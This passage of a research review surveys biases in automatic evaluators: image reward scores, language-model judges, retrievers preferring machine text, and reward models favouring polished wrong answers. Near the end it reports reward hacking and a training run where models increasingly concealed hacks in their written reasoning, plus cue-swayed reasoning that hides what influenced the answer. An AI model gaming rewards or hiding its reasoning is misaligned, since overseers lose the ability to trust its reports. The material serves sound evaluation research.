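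A person who prefers a glossy fake to a dull photograph has not made a mistake, unlike the viewers who took generated faces for real ones. A preference model that reproduces this choice works as its developers intended, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The mistake is using its score to measure realism.

### What optimising the scores does to images

Training an image generator on a preference score can raise the score while people like the images less. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generation this way. Reward models for text have a similar problem.

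In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator, Janus-Pro, separately on each of several rewards. With HPSv2 as the reward, its images became vivid and oversaturated, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 training steps. With every reward, the images contained structural faults such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets.

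To find out why the rewards did not discourage such faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of generated images in which one image had visible faults and the other did not. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the faulty one higher in 94, which is consistent with guessing. ImageReward favored the clean image in 133 pairs and the faulty one in 62, with seven ties. A widely used aesthetic predictor scored the faulty image higher in 118 pairs, and the quality measure MANIQA did so in 122. Both results are worse than guessing by more than luck would easily explain. Because all the images were generated, the test shows insensitivity to faults but not a preference for fakes over photographs.

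Other teams report similar changes in colour and texture. In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that HPSv2 favours red tones and PickScore purple ones, and that images optimised for either tend to look like cartoons or art, with oily skin in portraits. Ma and colleagues found that training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 added meaningless accessories and spots of light to its images. They also found that training on HPSv3 gave more natural colours and fewer distortions, but they judged this from example images rather than measuring it.

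Optimising a preference score can make images more realistic. On the WISE benchmark, training on HPSv2 raised Janus-Pro's realism score from 0.355 to 0.452, while its aesthetic score rose much more, from 0.379 to 0.612. Janus-Pro's images were poor to begin with, so there was room to improve both. The outcome was worse for Stable Diffusion 3, a stronger generator. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *The Image as Its Own Reward* that human judges found its images more attractive after training on PickScore, but lower in quality.

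### Rewards for realism

The most direct alternative to a preference score is a detector of generated images. Ye and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, a popular open generator, to make images that two such detectors would classify as real. A third score rewarded images for matching the prompt. They compared the result with training on preference scores, using GPT-5 to choose the more realistic picture from pairs of a generated image and a photograph:

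| Reward | Chosen over the photograph | "Real" score from a detector not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 14.9 |
| PickScore | 23.0% | 12.8 |
| HPSv2.1 | 19.1% | 11.5 |
| Detectors | 43.4% | 31.7 |

PickScore and HPSv2.1 made the images more convincing to GPT-5 but slightly less convincing to the detector. Detector rewards produced much larger gains on both measures. Even then, GPT-5 chose the real photograph over the generated image in most pairs.

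In the same experiments, preference scores tracked realism poorly. The original FLUX.1-dev and the version trained on detectors had almost identical average HPSv3 scores, 13.58 and 13.61, although GPT-5 chose the detector-trained version's images over photographs more than three times as often. When Ye and colleagues added a language model that rewrote prompts to include realistic detail and small imperfections, GPT-5 chose the generated image 50.2% of the time, but the average HPSv3 score fell to 11.11.

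A drawback of using detectors as rewards is that the generator learns to get past them. It can also learn their shortcuts. If a detector treats compression as a sign of a photograph, a generator could raise its reward by imitating compression without making the image look more realistic. The improvement on a detector not used in training suggests that this was not the main effect here, though different detectors can share a shortcut.

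A reward model can also keep learning as the generator improves. *AdaGen* (2026) trains its reward model alongside the generator to tell real images from generated ones, so it needs no human preference data. Mao and colleagues instead start from PickScore. If the generator's images score higher on average than a set of high-quality reference images, a sign of inversion, they retrain the reward model to score the references higher.

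Mao and colleagues also observe that existing reward models give low scores to many high-quality reference images. Another generator, Qwen-Image, made the references used in training, so these scores don't show that the models undervalue photographs. The method teaches one generator to imitate another, and its results are weak evidence about realism. When a general-purpose vision network replaced PickScore, human judges found the images more attractive than those of the original Stable Diffusion 3 in 72.4% of comparisons.

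Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward prompts a vision-language model to say whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability that the model answers "no." An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using about 200 generated images. ArtifactReward scored the artifact-free image higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs. Adding it to HPSv2 raised Janus-Pro's realism score on WISE from 0.452 to 0.576 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547.

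### Appeal and faithfulness to the prompt

An attractive image may also fail to show what the user asked for. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 310 long prompts from a public website where people vote on generated images. A language model broke each prompt into about 30 yes-or-no questions, and another model answered them from the image. Some questions depend on others, so if a requested cat is missing, a question about its colour automatically counts as failed. The score is the share of questions answered "yes", so a "faithful" image here is one that matches the prompt, whether or not it looks realistic.

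The best of 11 commercial systems, a version of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.855, and the worst, Ideogram 3, scored 0.523. Recraft V4 ranked 29th in the public vote but fourth of the 11 for faithfulness, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranked 15th in the vote but tenth for faithfulness. Popularity and faithfulness are moderately correlated in Ban and colleagues' table, although they conclude that popularity does not predict faithfulness. The rank correlation is about 0.65, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the most popular system was also the most faithful.

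When Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone, its HPSv3 score rose by 33% but its faithfulness fell by about 14%. A language-model judge that compared images on both faithfulness and quality preferred the trained model's images to the original model's in only 32.9% of comparisons. Training on PickScore alone left that preference close to even, at 52.2%. Training on a combination of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and a fourth reward model produced images that the judge preferred to the original's in only 38.2% of comparisons, so averaging several preference scores did not cancel their shared bias.

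Combining PickScore with the checklist worked better. The team standardised each reward within its group of images before adding them, so that neither would outweigh the other. On FLUX.1-dev, faithfulness rose by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%, whereas training on either reward alone lowered the other. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, human voters preferred the combined version to the version trained on HPSv3 in 63.0% of comparisons, but preferred it to the original model in only 55.9%.

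## Language-model judges that prefer machine text to human text

Developers use language-model judges to compare summarisers, chatbots and search engines because human raters are slower and more expensive. They usually ask the judge to rate quality or relevance, not to identify who wrote the text. Scoring a machine text above a human one is therefore a mistake only if the human text was at least as good, which is hard to establish.

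### Nine judges and two collections of summaries

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested nine fairly small judges, with about 1 to 12 billion parameters, on summaries of news stories and how-to articles. Some judges favour longer texts, so the researchers kept only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words. This left 286 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 276 from WikiSum. Five models wrote competing summaries of about 100 words. The study produced 6,744 machine summaries and over 94,000 judgments.

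The judge read the article, the human summary and one machine summary, then named the better summary. Many judges favour whichever text comes first or last, so the judge saw each pair in both orders. A choice counted only if the judge picked the same summary both times. Otherwise the pair counted as a tie.

The researchers also measured how much each machine summary overlapped with the human one by averaging four standard scores (two versions each of ROUGE and BLEU) that count shared words and short phrases. A score of 1 means the texts are identical. Ordinary machine summaries all scored below 0.55, so to cover the upper part of the scale, they had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping long phrases intact.

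All nine judges rarely chose the human summary, however much it overlapped with the machine one. All but the smallest judge, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, chose the machine summary more often the less it resembled the human one. Ties became more common at high overlap. The Mistral judge, for example, consistently chose the machine summary in fewer than a quarter of pairs once the overlap passed 0.5. Larger judges tended to take the last summary in a tie and smaller ones the first, but both showed the same pattern. The judges also favoured summaries written by the smallest Gemma model, so a machine summary did not need to come from a strong model to win.

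The judges chose directly between a human text and a machine text, so their preference is measured rather than inferred, but its cause is less certain. Fang and colleagues suggest that judges respond to some feature of style that language models share. But summaries that overlap little with the human version may also report different facts, and those with the highest overlap were rewrites that took their content from the human version. The preference would therefore also fade as overlap increased if the models had selected better facts than the human writers.

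### Flawed human references

Nobody in that study checked which summaries were better, and there are reasons to doubt the human ones. The CNN/DailyMail summaries are bullet-point highlights that accompanied the articles online. The models were instructed to cover a whole article in 100 words, but the people who wrote the highlights were not trying to do that. The judge may therefore have preferred the model summaries because they were better. Each article also had only one human summary, so a weak one could not be replaced.

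Human annotations in search datasets have similar faults. *Syntriever* (Kim and Baek, 2025) used GPT-4o to write passages for training a search system, and then to check whether the correct answer to a question could be derived directly from a given passage. For HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer, 84% of the passages that the dataset marks as correct passed this check, compared with 88% of the synthetic ones. With 1,000 passages of each kind, a gap of four percentage points is unlikely to be chance.

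The comparison is still biased toward the synthetic passages. GPT-4o had already checked them and removed about 15% as probable fabrications, while the human passages were not filtered. If none of the removed passages contained the answer, their figure before filtering would have been about 75%. GPT-4o was also judging its own writing. The firmer finding is that about one in six "correct" human passages gives only part of the answer or an indirect clue, so a judge that ranks a complete machine passage above one of these may be right.

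An experiment to separate a deserved preference from a bias should compare human and machine texts that convey the same facts, follow the same instructions and have about the same length, and should show them to the judge in both orders. It also needs a standard that does not depend on a language model, such as blind human raters or answers that a program can check. The bias is the amount by which the judge favours machine text beyond what that standard supports. Fang and colleagues controlled length and order but had no such standard.

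### Stories that people rated about equally

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, did collect human ratings. They took 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each. People and one large open-weight judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written them. Six of the qualities were:

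| Quality | People, human stories | People, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People rated the machine stories slightly higher on 10 of the 11 qualities, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all 11.

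The judge gave every machine story full marks on six qualities, including creativity, originality and fluency, so a human story could at best tie on these. If the judge gave only whole marks, the human stories' average of 4.90 for creativity means that at most ten of the 100 scored below 5, so at least 90% of pairs were ties. For fluency, up to 57 human stories could have scored below 5. The judge did prefer the machine stories, but the size of the preference depends heavily on the quality and is hard to measure when nearly every story scores 5.

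The judge's marks were also a poor guide to which human stories people liked. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the agreement was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Tutone and colleagues found that the judge gave lower marks to stories that were less predictable to it, even for originality and novelty. People's marks showed the same tendency, but only weakly.

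The experiment used only one judge, and the human and machine stories came from different writing prompts, so some of the gap could reflect the stories' subjects. However, the human raters read the same stories and did not see a comparable difference.

### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films. Both options were the same item, described once by a human and once by a machine. The human-written texts were 109 product descriptions from an online shop, 100 abstracts from published papers and 250 plot summaries from Wikipedia. Each pair appeared in both orders.

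The researchers counted a preference as bias only if the models chose the machine description more often than people did. These are the shares for descriptions by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5:

| Item | Writer | People chose the machine version | Models chose the machine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
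| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The evidence is strongest for products. The models wrote from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from each human description, so both versions had largely the same facts. People preferred the human version and the models preferred the machine one. Better writing can't explain a gap that wide, because people would notice it too. For papers and films, people liked GPT-4's versions too, so the gap is much smaller. The film summaries are also less well matched, because the models received only a title and a year and had to rely on memory.

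The human comparison is small, with 13 raters in all and six for each kind of item. Raters could answer "no preference", and the preprint, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), counted these answers against the machine text. Without them, people's preference for GPT-4's text in the preprint rises from 60% to 65% for abstracts and from 28% to 30% for product descriptions. If the later figures use the same method, they slightly overstate the gap between language models and people for papers, and the finding for products hardly changes.

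In the preprint, the researchers claimed discrimination against humans only for products and called the result for papers inconclusive. They reasoned that a well-written abstract can be honest evidence of a well-written paper, whereas an advertisement's style is little evidence of the product's quality. They conceded that the models might be better than people at choosing products, though they thought bias was more likely.

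### A model's own text or any model's text

Researchers often describe this behaviour as self-preference, meaning that a model favours its own writing. The same data allow a test of that description, because the five models acted both as writers and as judges. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices and split each result into four parts:

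share choosing the machine text = overall level + writer's effect + judge's effect + own-model premium

The writer's effect is how much all judges favor one model's text, and the judge's effect is how much one judge favors machine text in general. The premium applies only when a model judges its own text. It was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. Across all three, it was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could be zero. There was a 97% probability of detecting a true premium of five points.

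The models shared a far larger preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, which all five chose between 77% and 95% of the time. Text that a company writes to get one model to recommend its product would therefore work on the others too. Żatuchin sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands and discloses that interest, but the counts are public.

The reanalysis also shows that presentation order can easily distort such results. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, its choice depended on the order 72% of the time, compared with 26% for other models' descriptions. As a result, it seemed to favor its own text almost 20 points less than other machine text. Among pairs where it made the same choice in both orders, it favored its own text about two points more.

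Other experiments have found self-preference, including when models screen résumés (Xu, Li and Jiang, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2025). According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had generated to those written by people or other models, even after controls for content quality. The abstract puts the bias against human résumés at 68% to 88%, which may not equal the share of pairs the machine résumé won.

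Stricter controls tend to shrink the effect, according to Żatuchin's survey. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that when answers can be checked, strong judges' preference for their own answers is mostly deserved, because those answers are right. Chen, Wang and colleagues reduced self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in the same style. Yang, Hu and colleagues gave 20 judges pairs of equal quality, and eight favoured their own text while nine favoured the other text. Style and correctness therefore each explain part of the effect, and neither requires a model to recognise its own work.

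### Search systems and predictable text

The cause is easier to study in search systems than in chatbots, because researchers can retrain the search systems. A neural retriever turns the query and each passage into vectors, as CLIP does with captions and images, and ranks passages by how well their vectors match the query's. Several teams have found that retrievers rank a passage higher after a language model rewrites it without changing its meaning, which they call source bias.

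In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) propose that retrievers overrate predictable text. Machine rewrites usually have lower perplexity than their originals, meaning that a language model can predict them more easily. The researchers tested the idea by having Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures. At a lower temperature, a model picks unlikely words less often, so its text is more predictable. As perplexity fell, scores from the retriever ANCE rose, with correlations below −0.8 on all three datasets.

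Those correlations compare averages at each temperature, so they show a steady trend without showing that it matters much for a single passage. The researchers also estimated the effect with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts perplexity from whether a person or a machine wrote the passage, and the second predicts the relevance score from that result. With only two kinds of author, this amounts to

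effect = (machine score − human score) / (machine perplexity − human perplexity)

where every term is an average. The estimate was negative, as the theory predicts, in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and ten of these were statistically significant. On the dataset SCIDOCS, only one of six was. The method assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If retrievers responded to some other trait of machine text, the formula would still give a negative number, so it cannot show that perplexity is the cause.

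Wang and colleagues also reduced the bias without retraining the retriever. They used a small sample to estimate the effect of perplexity on scores, then subtracted that effect from each passage's score.

### What retrievers learn from relevance labels

Two later studies point to training data. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with relevant passages marked by people. They mixed human passages with Llama 2 rewrites and recorded how often each version of a correct passage came first. From their figures, the machine version's share of these first places was:

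| Retriever | Test set | Before MS MARCO | After MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | SciFact | 45% | 56% |
| Contriever | NQ320K | 45% | 56% |
| E5 | SciFact | 79% | 60% |
| E5 | NQ320K | 37% | 54% |

Before this training, Contriever favoured human text, and E5's preference varied by dataset. Afterwards, both mildly favoured machine text. The figure was 56% on both SciFact and NQ320K, which could be chance on SciFact's 300 test queries but is reliable on NQ320K's 7,830.

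Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation directly. They attached a word-predicting layer to the trained retrievers, so that perplexity would reflect what the retrievers had learned. The agreement between this perplexity and relevance was close to chance. In another experiment, training on machine-written passages produced a strong preference for machine text, while training on human passages from the test domain had inconsistent effects.

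Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* that the MS MARCO passages people had marked as relevant had lower perplexity than the rest of the collection and used slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever trained to find relevant passages can therefore learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance, and later favor machine text because of it.

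All five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on all 14 test datasets, though some differences were not significant. General-purpose models and those trained without labels had mixed preferences. Lengthening the machine passages, which were often shorter than the originals, changed the size of the preference but not its direction.

The researchers then changed the irrelevant passages used in training. One version used only passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, so both sides of each comparison were similarly well written. The usual version added an irrelevant passage from the full collection for each query, and a third version used only passages from the full collection. Machine text filled 51.2%, 54.9% and 55.5% of the top five places respectively, with higher places counting for more. Matching the two sides removed most of the bias but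 also made the retriever worse at finding relevant passages. The versions differed in the difficulty of their irrelevant passages as well as the fluency, so fluency may not explain the whole difference.

This is close to Setting A in the worked example, with relevant passages in place of genuine photographs. The retriever learned to score polished writing higher because the *irrelevant* examples lacked polish. People had written both kinds of example, and the relevant ones were better written, so flawed genuine examples were not the cause. Perplexity is only a small part of what the retrievers learned, since its correlation with their scores was between −0.021 and −0.033 over about 57.6 million query-passage pairs.

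Huang and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no retraining. They averaged the difference between the vectors of machine passages and their human originals, and scaled the result to length 1. If n is this direction and v is a passage's vector, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − (v · n) n

where v · n measures how far the passage lies in the machine direction. On five datasets, this left ANCE with about 10% of its original bias and four other retrievers with 48% to 67%. The researchers estimated the direction from other datasets, and it also worked on most tests with rewrites from a newer model. The correction therefore does not depend on having examples from the system that wrote the text.

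### A judge that did not prefer rewritten passages

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found no preference for machine text in a study at Google DeepMind. They took 4,000 search queries, each paired with a human-written passage, and split the pairs equally across four levels of relevance. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote every passage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the originals and the rewrites for relevance on a four-point scale. The rewrites received slightly more low grades than the originals.

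In a second test, the researchers put passages in the best order according to human labels and had the judge grade the lists. Replacing all the originals with rewrites changed the list's score from 0.883 to 0.868 on one set of queries and from 0.818 to 0.825 on another. Neither change was significant. This test is weak evidence about preferences between human and machine text, because the rewritten lists contained no human passages alongside the machine ones.

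The same judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, strongly favored passages that a language model had *selected*. Human assessors gave the ideal ordering a score of 0.892 and the best language-model ranking 0.747, while Gemini gave them 0.864 and 0.947. Balog and colleagues attribute this reversal to a bias toward rankings made by language models. Ranking and judging are nearly the same task, so a judge may repeat a ranker's mistakes.

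Several differences in design could explain why the judge did not prefer rewritten text. It graded each passage alone, so a preference strong enough to decide a direct choice could still be too small to change a grade. It also had a narrower task, judging whether a passage answered a query. That depends mostly on the passage's facts, which rewriting is meant to preserve, while choosing the best summary or the most appealing product leaves more room for style. Grading texts one at a time cannot be the whole explanation, because the judge in the story study also graded texts separately and still favoured machine text. That judge rated fluency and creativity, and the stories did not share a plot.

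## Reward models that favour polished answers over faithful ones

Like a biased judge, a biased reward model distorts the ranking of existing texts. It also shapes new ones, because developers train chatbots to raise its score. The fakes here are answers that look good but are wrong, or that give a misleading account of the reasoning behind them.

### From human choices to a trained chatbot

As with image generators, engineers train a chatbot's reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then use its scores to choose among several answers or to adjust the chatbot's weights.

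*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a reward model scoring a wrong answer above a correct one. The correct answer, that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. Its lead of 0.18 over the correct answer corresponds to a predicted preference of only 54% for the wrong one.

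Training can turn this small lead into a near-certainty. Developers usually maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the original chatbot)

where the distance measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved, and β sets how much that movement costs. The ideal solution makes each answer's new probability proportional to

old probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the original chatbot gives only the correct answer and the padded wrong one, each half the time:

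| β | Share of wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 97% |

With no penalty, the optimal solution is to give the wrong answer every time. Training moves toward these limits if it runs long enough. The limits also depend on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the same six reward models both to select a chatbot's answers and to train it. The chatbot was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. For selection, it wrote 16 answers to each question and each reward model picked one. For training, they used PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with β set to zero. A language-model judge then scored the answers against a list of what each user wanted. The original chatbot averaged 0.136.

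| Reward model | Accuracy on test pairs | Score, best of 16 | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |

Selecting from 16 answers helped with every reward model. Training helped much more with two of them, but with two others it left the chatbot worse than before. With InternLM2-20B, the score on arts questions fell from 0.123 to 0.007. Researchers call this over-optimisation, where the chatbot keeps raising its reward after the reward has stopped tracking what people want. Every run set the penalty weight β to zero, so the experiment can't show how much a penalty would have helped. Unstable training may also have contributed to the collapse.

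A reward model's accuracy on pairs poorly predicted the score of the chatbot trained with it. Across six models, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.37, and the least accurate reward model produced the second-best chatbot. Ma and colleagues argue, however, that their benchmark predicts the effects of training better than earlier ones do.

### Correct answers against elaborate wrong ones

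Older tests of reward models often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could pass by recognising the strong model's style. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write most of the correct and incorrect answers in RM-Bench.

The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in four areas. For general questions, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked both versions. For maths and code, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept one right and one wrong, according to known solutions or automatic tests. For safety, the correct behaviour is to refuse a harmful request, or to answer a harmless one that sounds alarming.

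Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. A correct answer to a general question averages 40 tokens in the short style, 351 in the detailed style and 423 with Markdown. Combining the styles gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
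| **Correct, short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer is always the more elaborate one. A reward model that gives style more weight than correctness will do well on the easy comparisons and fail the hard ones.

Accuracy in the hard comparisons was 46.6%, so the wrong answer scored higher in about 53% of pairs. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy figure as an average for leading models, while its introduction gives it for one of them, Skywork-Reward. The preference for wrong answers is measured, since each comparison uses two scores for the same prompt, but it is slight. If each prompt counts as one observation, accuracy is only about two standard errors below chance.

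Style has a much larger effect than the gap between 46.6% and chance suggests. One version of Skywork-Reward averaged 70.1% over all nine comparisons. If the 46.6% belongs to the same version, its accuracy on the easy and normal comparisons averaged about 82%. The model could therefore often tell right from wrong, but did no better than chance when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

The styles differ less in length on code, where short answers average about 500 tokens and the longest about 660, so a preference for length can affect the results less. On general questions, wrong answers are about 15% longer than correct ones within each detailed style, so a reward model that rewards length will slightly favour the wrong answer even in the "normal" comparisons.

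Size alone did not solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward, which is far larger than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward, averaged 69.5% overall. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists similar overall RM-Bench scores for older models used as baselines: 67.1% for InternLM2-7B, 69.0% for Eurus-RM-7B and 67.1% for Starling-RM-34B. Because these models are older and their scores average over all the style combinations, the figures don't show whether newer reward models still fall below chance on the hard comparisons.

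### Answers that leave out what swayed them

An answer can also look better because it omits something awkward about how the model reached it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, studied this with multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU. They asked each question once normally and once with a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They kept only the cases in which the model switched to the cued answer.

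In this experiment, the written reasoning is faithful if it describes the cue's influence on the answer, not just the professor's opinion, and unfaithful otherwise. A response can be faithful whether or not its answer is correct, but faithful responses usually end in a wrong answer because the models answered most questions correctly until the cue swayed them.

One question asked which culture, known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly chose Mississippian without the cue but switched to Hohokam with it. The faithful response said that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that the professor's choice deserved respect. The unfaithful response claimed only that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds.

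Chua and Evans tested which kind of response a reward model would favour. They sampled each reasoning model ten times per question and looked for a faithful and an unfaithful response with the same final answer. They had no access to the reward models that companies use in training, so they prompted GPT-4o to act as one. They told GPT-4o to rate each response separately from 0 to 10, with higher ratings for responses that followed the user's instructions. In the temple-mound example, the faithful response received 0 and the unfaithful one 9.

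Excluding ties, GPT-4o rated the response with unfaithful reasoning higher in 63% of pairs from Google's reasoning model and 71% of pairs from Qwen's. If many pairs were tied, it rated the unfaithful response higher in a smaller share of all pairs.

The results for individual cues are higher and less certain. For Google's model, they range from 65% to 86%, with margins of error of 15 to 20 percentage points. The overall rate of 63% can't be an average of these four rates, since all of them are higher, so the two sets of results must cover different pairs or use different calculations.

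Some prompts gave GPT-4o a reason to mark down faithful responses. Two kinds of cue came with an instruction not to be biased by them, so a response that disclosed the cue's influence also showed that the instruction had been broken. But the preference for unfaithful responses remained strong when the cue was the professor's opinion or a black square marking one of the options, and neither of these came with such an instruction.

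Chua and Evans suggest that a reward model isn't shown that the answer would have been different without the cue, so it may score an honest account of the cue's influence as if it were made up. Reward models are also trained on people's choices, and people may prefer a confident explanation to one full of doubts and changes of mind. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two possible causes.

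Length could also explain this result, because the unfaithful responses were often shorter. Always choosing the shorter response would have meant picking the unfaithful one in 69% of pairs from Google's model, 82% from Qwen's and 73% from DeepSeek's. For Google's and Qwen's models, that is more often than GPT-4o picked it. In RM-Bench, wrong answers gained from extra detail instead, so polish can't simply mean length.

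### Training pressure on written reasoning

GPT-4o's ratings show which responses would earn more reward, but Chua and Evans did not train a model on them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a run that put training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google looked at reward hacking, meaning scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

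Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not acknowledge rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% drop overstates how much open hacking declined. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The model may still have mentioned many hacks, but in fewer or different words.

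In a comparable run where the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning, hack-related statements stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less.

Google's figures describe the trained model's behaviour and include no pairs of scores, so we can only infer that the reward favoured hacks the reasoning didn't mention. This is plausible, because if training lowered the reward for reasoning that mentioned a hack, the same hack would get a higher reward when the reasoning left it out.

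### Whether flawed human choices are to blame

One suspected cause of inversions in image detectors was poor-quality genuine examples in the training data. The equivalent for reward models would be bad choices by the people who compared the answers. If raters pick wrong answers because they sound convincing, the reward model learns the error from its labels. But even when raters choose well, the model could learn to reward length and formatting instead of correctness if the better answers are also longer and better formatted.

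This is Setting A in the worked example, with chosen answers replacing genuine photographs and correctness replacing the generator's trace. The reward model then fails when a wrong answer is more polished than the right one, as in RM-Bench's hard comparisons, even if every human choice in the training data was right.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, provide evidence of shortcuts. They trained 25 reward models on different parts of the same data, so that each pair of answers appeared in the training data of 20 models and not in that of the other five. For each pair, they calculated

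memorisation = P(correct, pair in training) − P(correct, pair left out)

where "correct" means that the reward model agrees with the person's choice. They did this for two datasets: PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs, and Community, with about 137,000. They then used 84 features of the answers, along with information about the users and conversations, to explain where the reward models succeeded and failed.

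In PRISM, where the answers came from 21 chatbots, the strongest influence on the reward models was which chatbot had written each answer. They had learned to favour the style of chatbots that people usually liked. When a person chose an answer from a less popular chatbot, the reward models often got that pair wrong unless they had memorised it from their training data. They also relied too heavily on length and on whether an answer complied with the request.

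These errors went against the raters' own choices, so faulty choices can't fully explain them. The reward models learned an average preference and applied it to cases where the rater had judged differently. Verhoeven and colleagues used a language model with 1 billion parameters, but a reduced test with a larger one led to the same conclusions. They measured success by agreement with people, which can't show how often the people themselves chose wrong answers.

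In Community, the reward models did worse on unseen pairs from people with no more than secondary education. Most of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues think the models memorised traits of that group. The problem is more with how the data was collected than with anyone's judgment.

Disagreement between raters is a different weakness. Wang and colleagues put agreement between annotators on a widely used dataset from Anthropic at only about 63%. If all pairs were equally difficult and the annotators chose independently, each annotator would have picked the more popular answer about 75% of the time. As with people's labels for faces, a shared bias could rank wrong answers highest, but random disagreement would not.

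Flattery is a plausible example of a shared bias. Chua and Evans cite earlier work in which the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 favoured answers that supported the user's opinion over correct ones. Verhoeven and colleagues found that sycophancy, which they measured by how far an answer supports the user's framing, explained little of their reward models' successes and failures. The two results are compatible, because a reward model can favour flattery when the user states a mistaken opinion but not rely on it in ordinary conversations.

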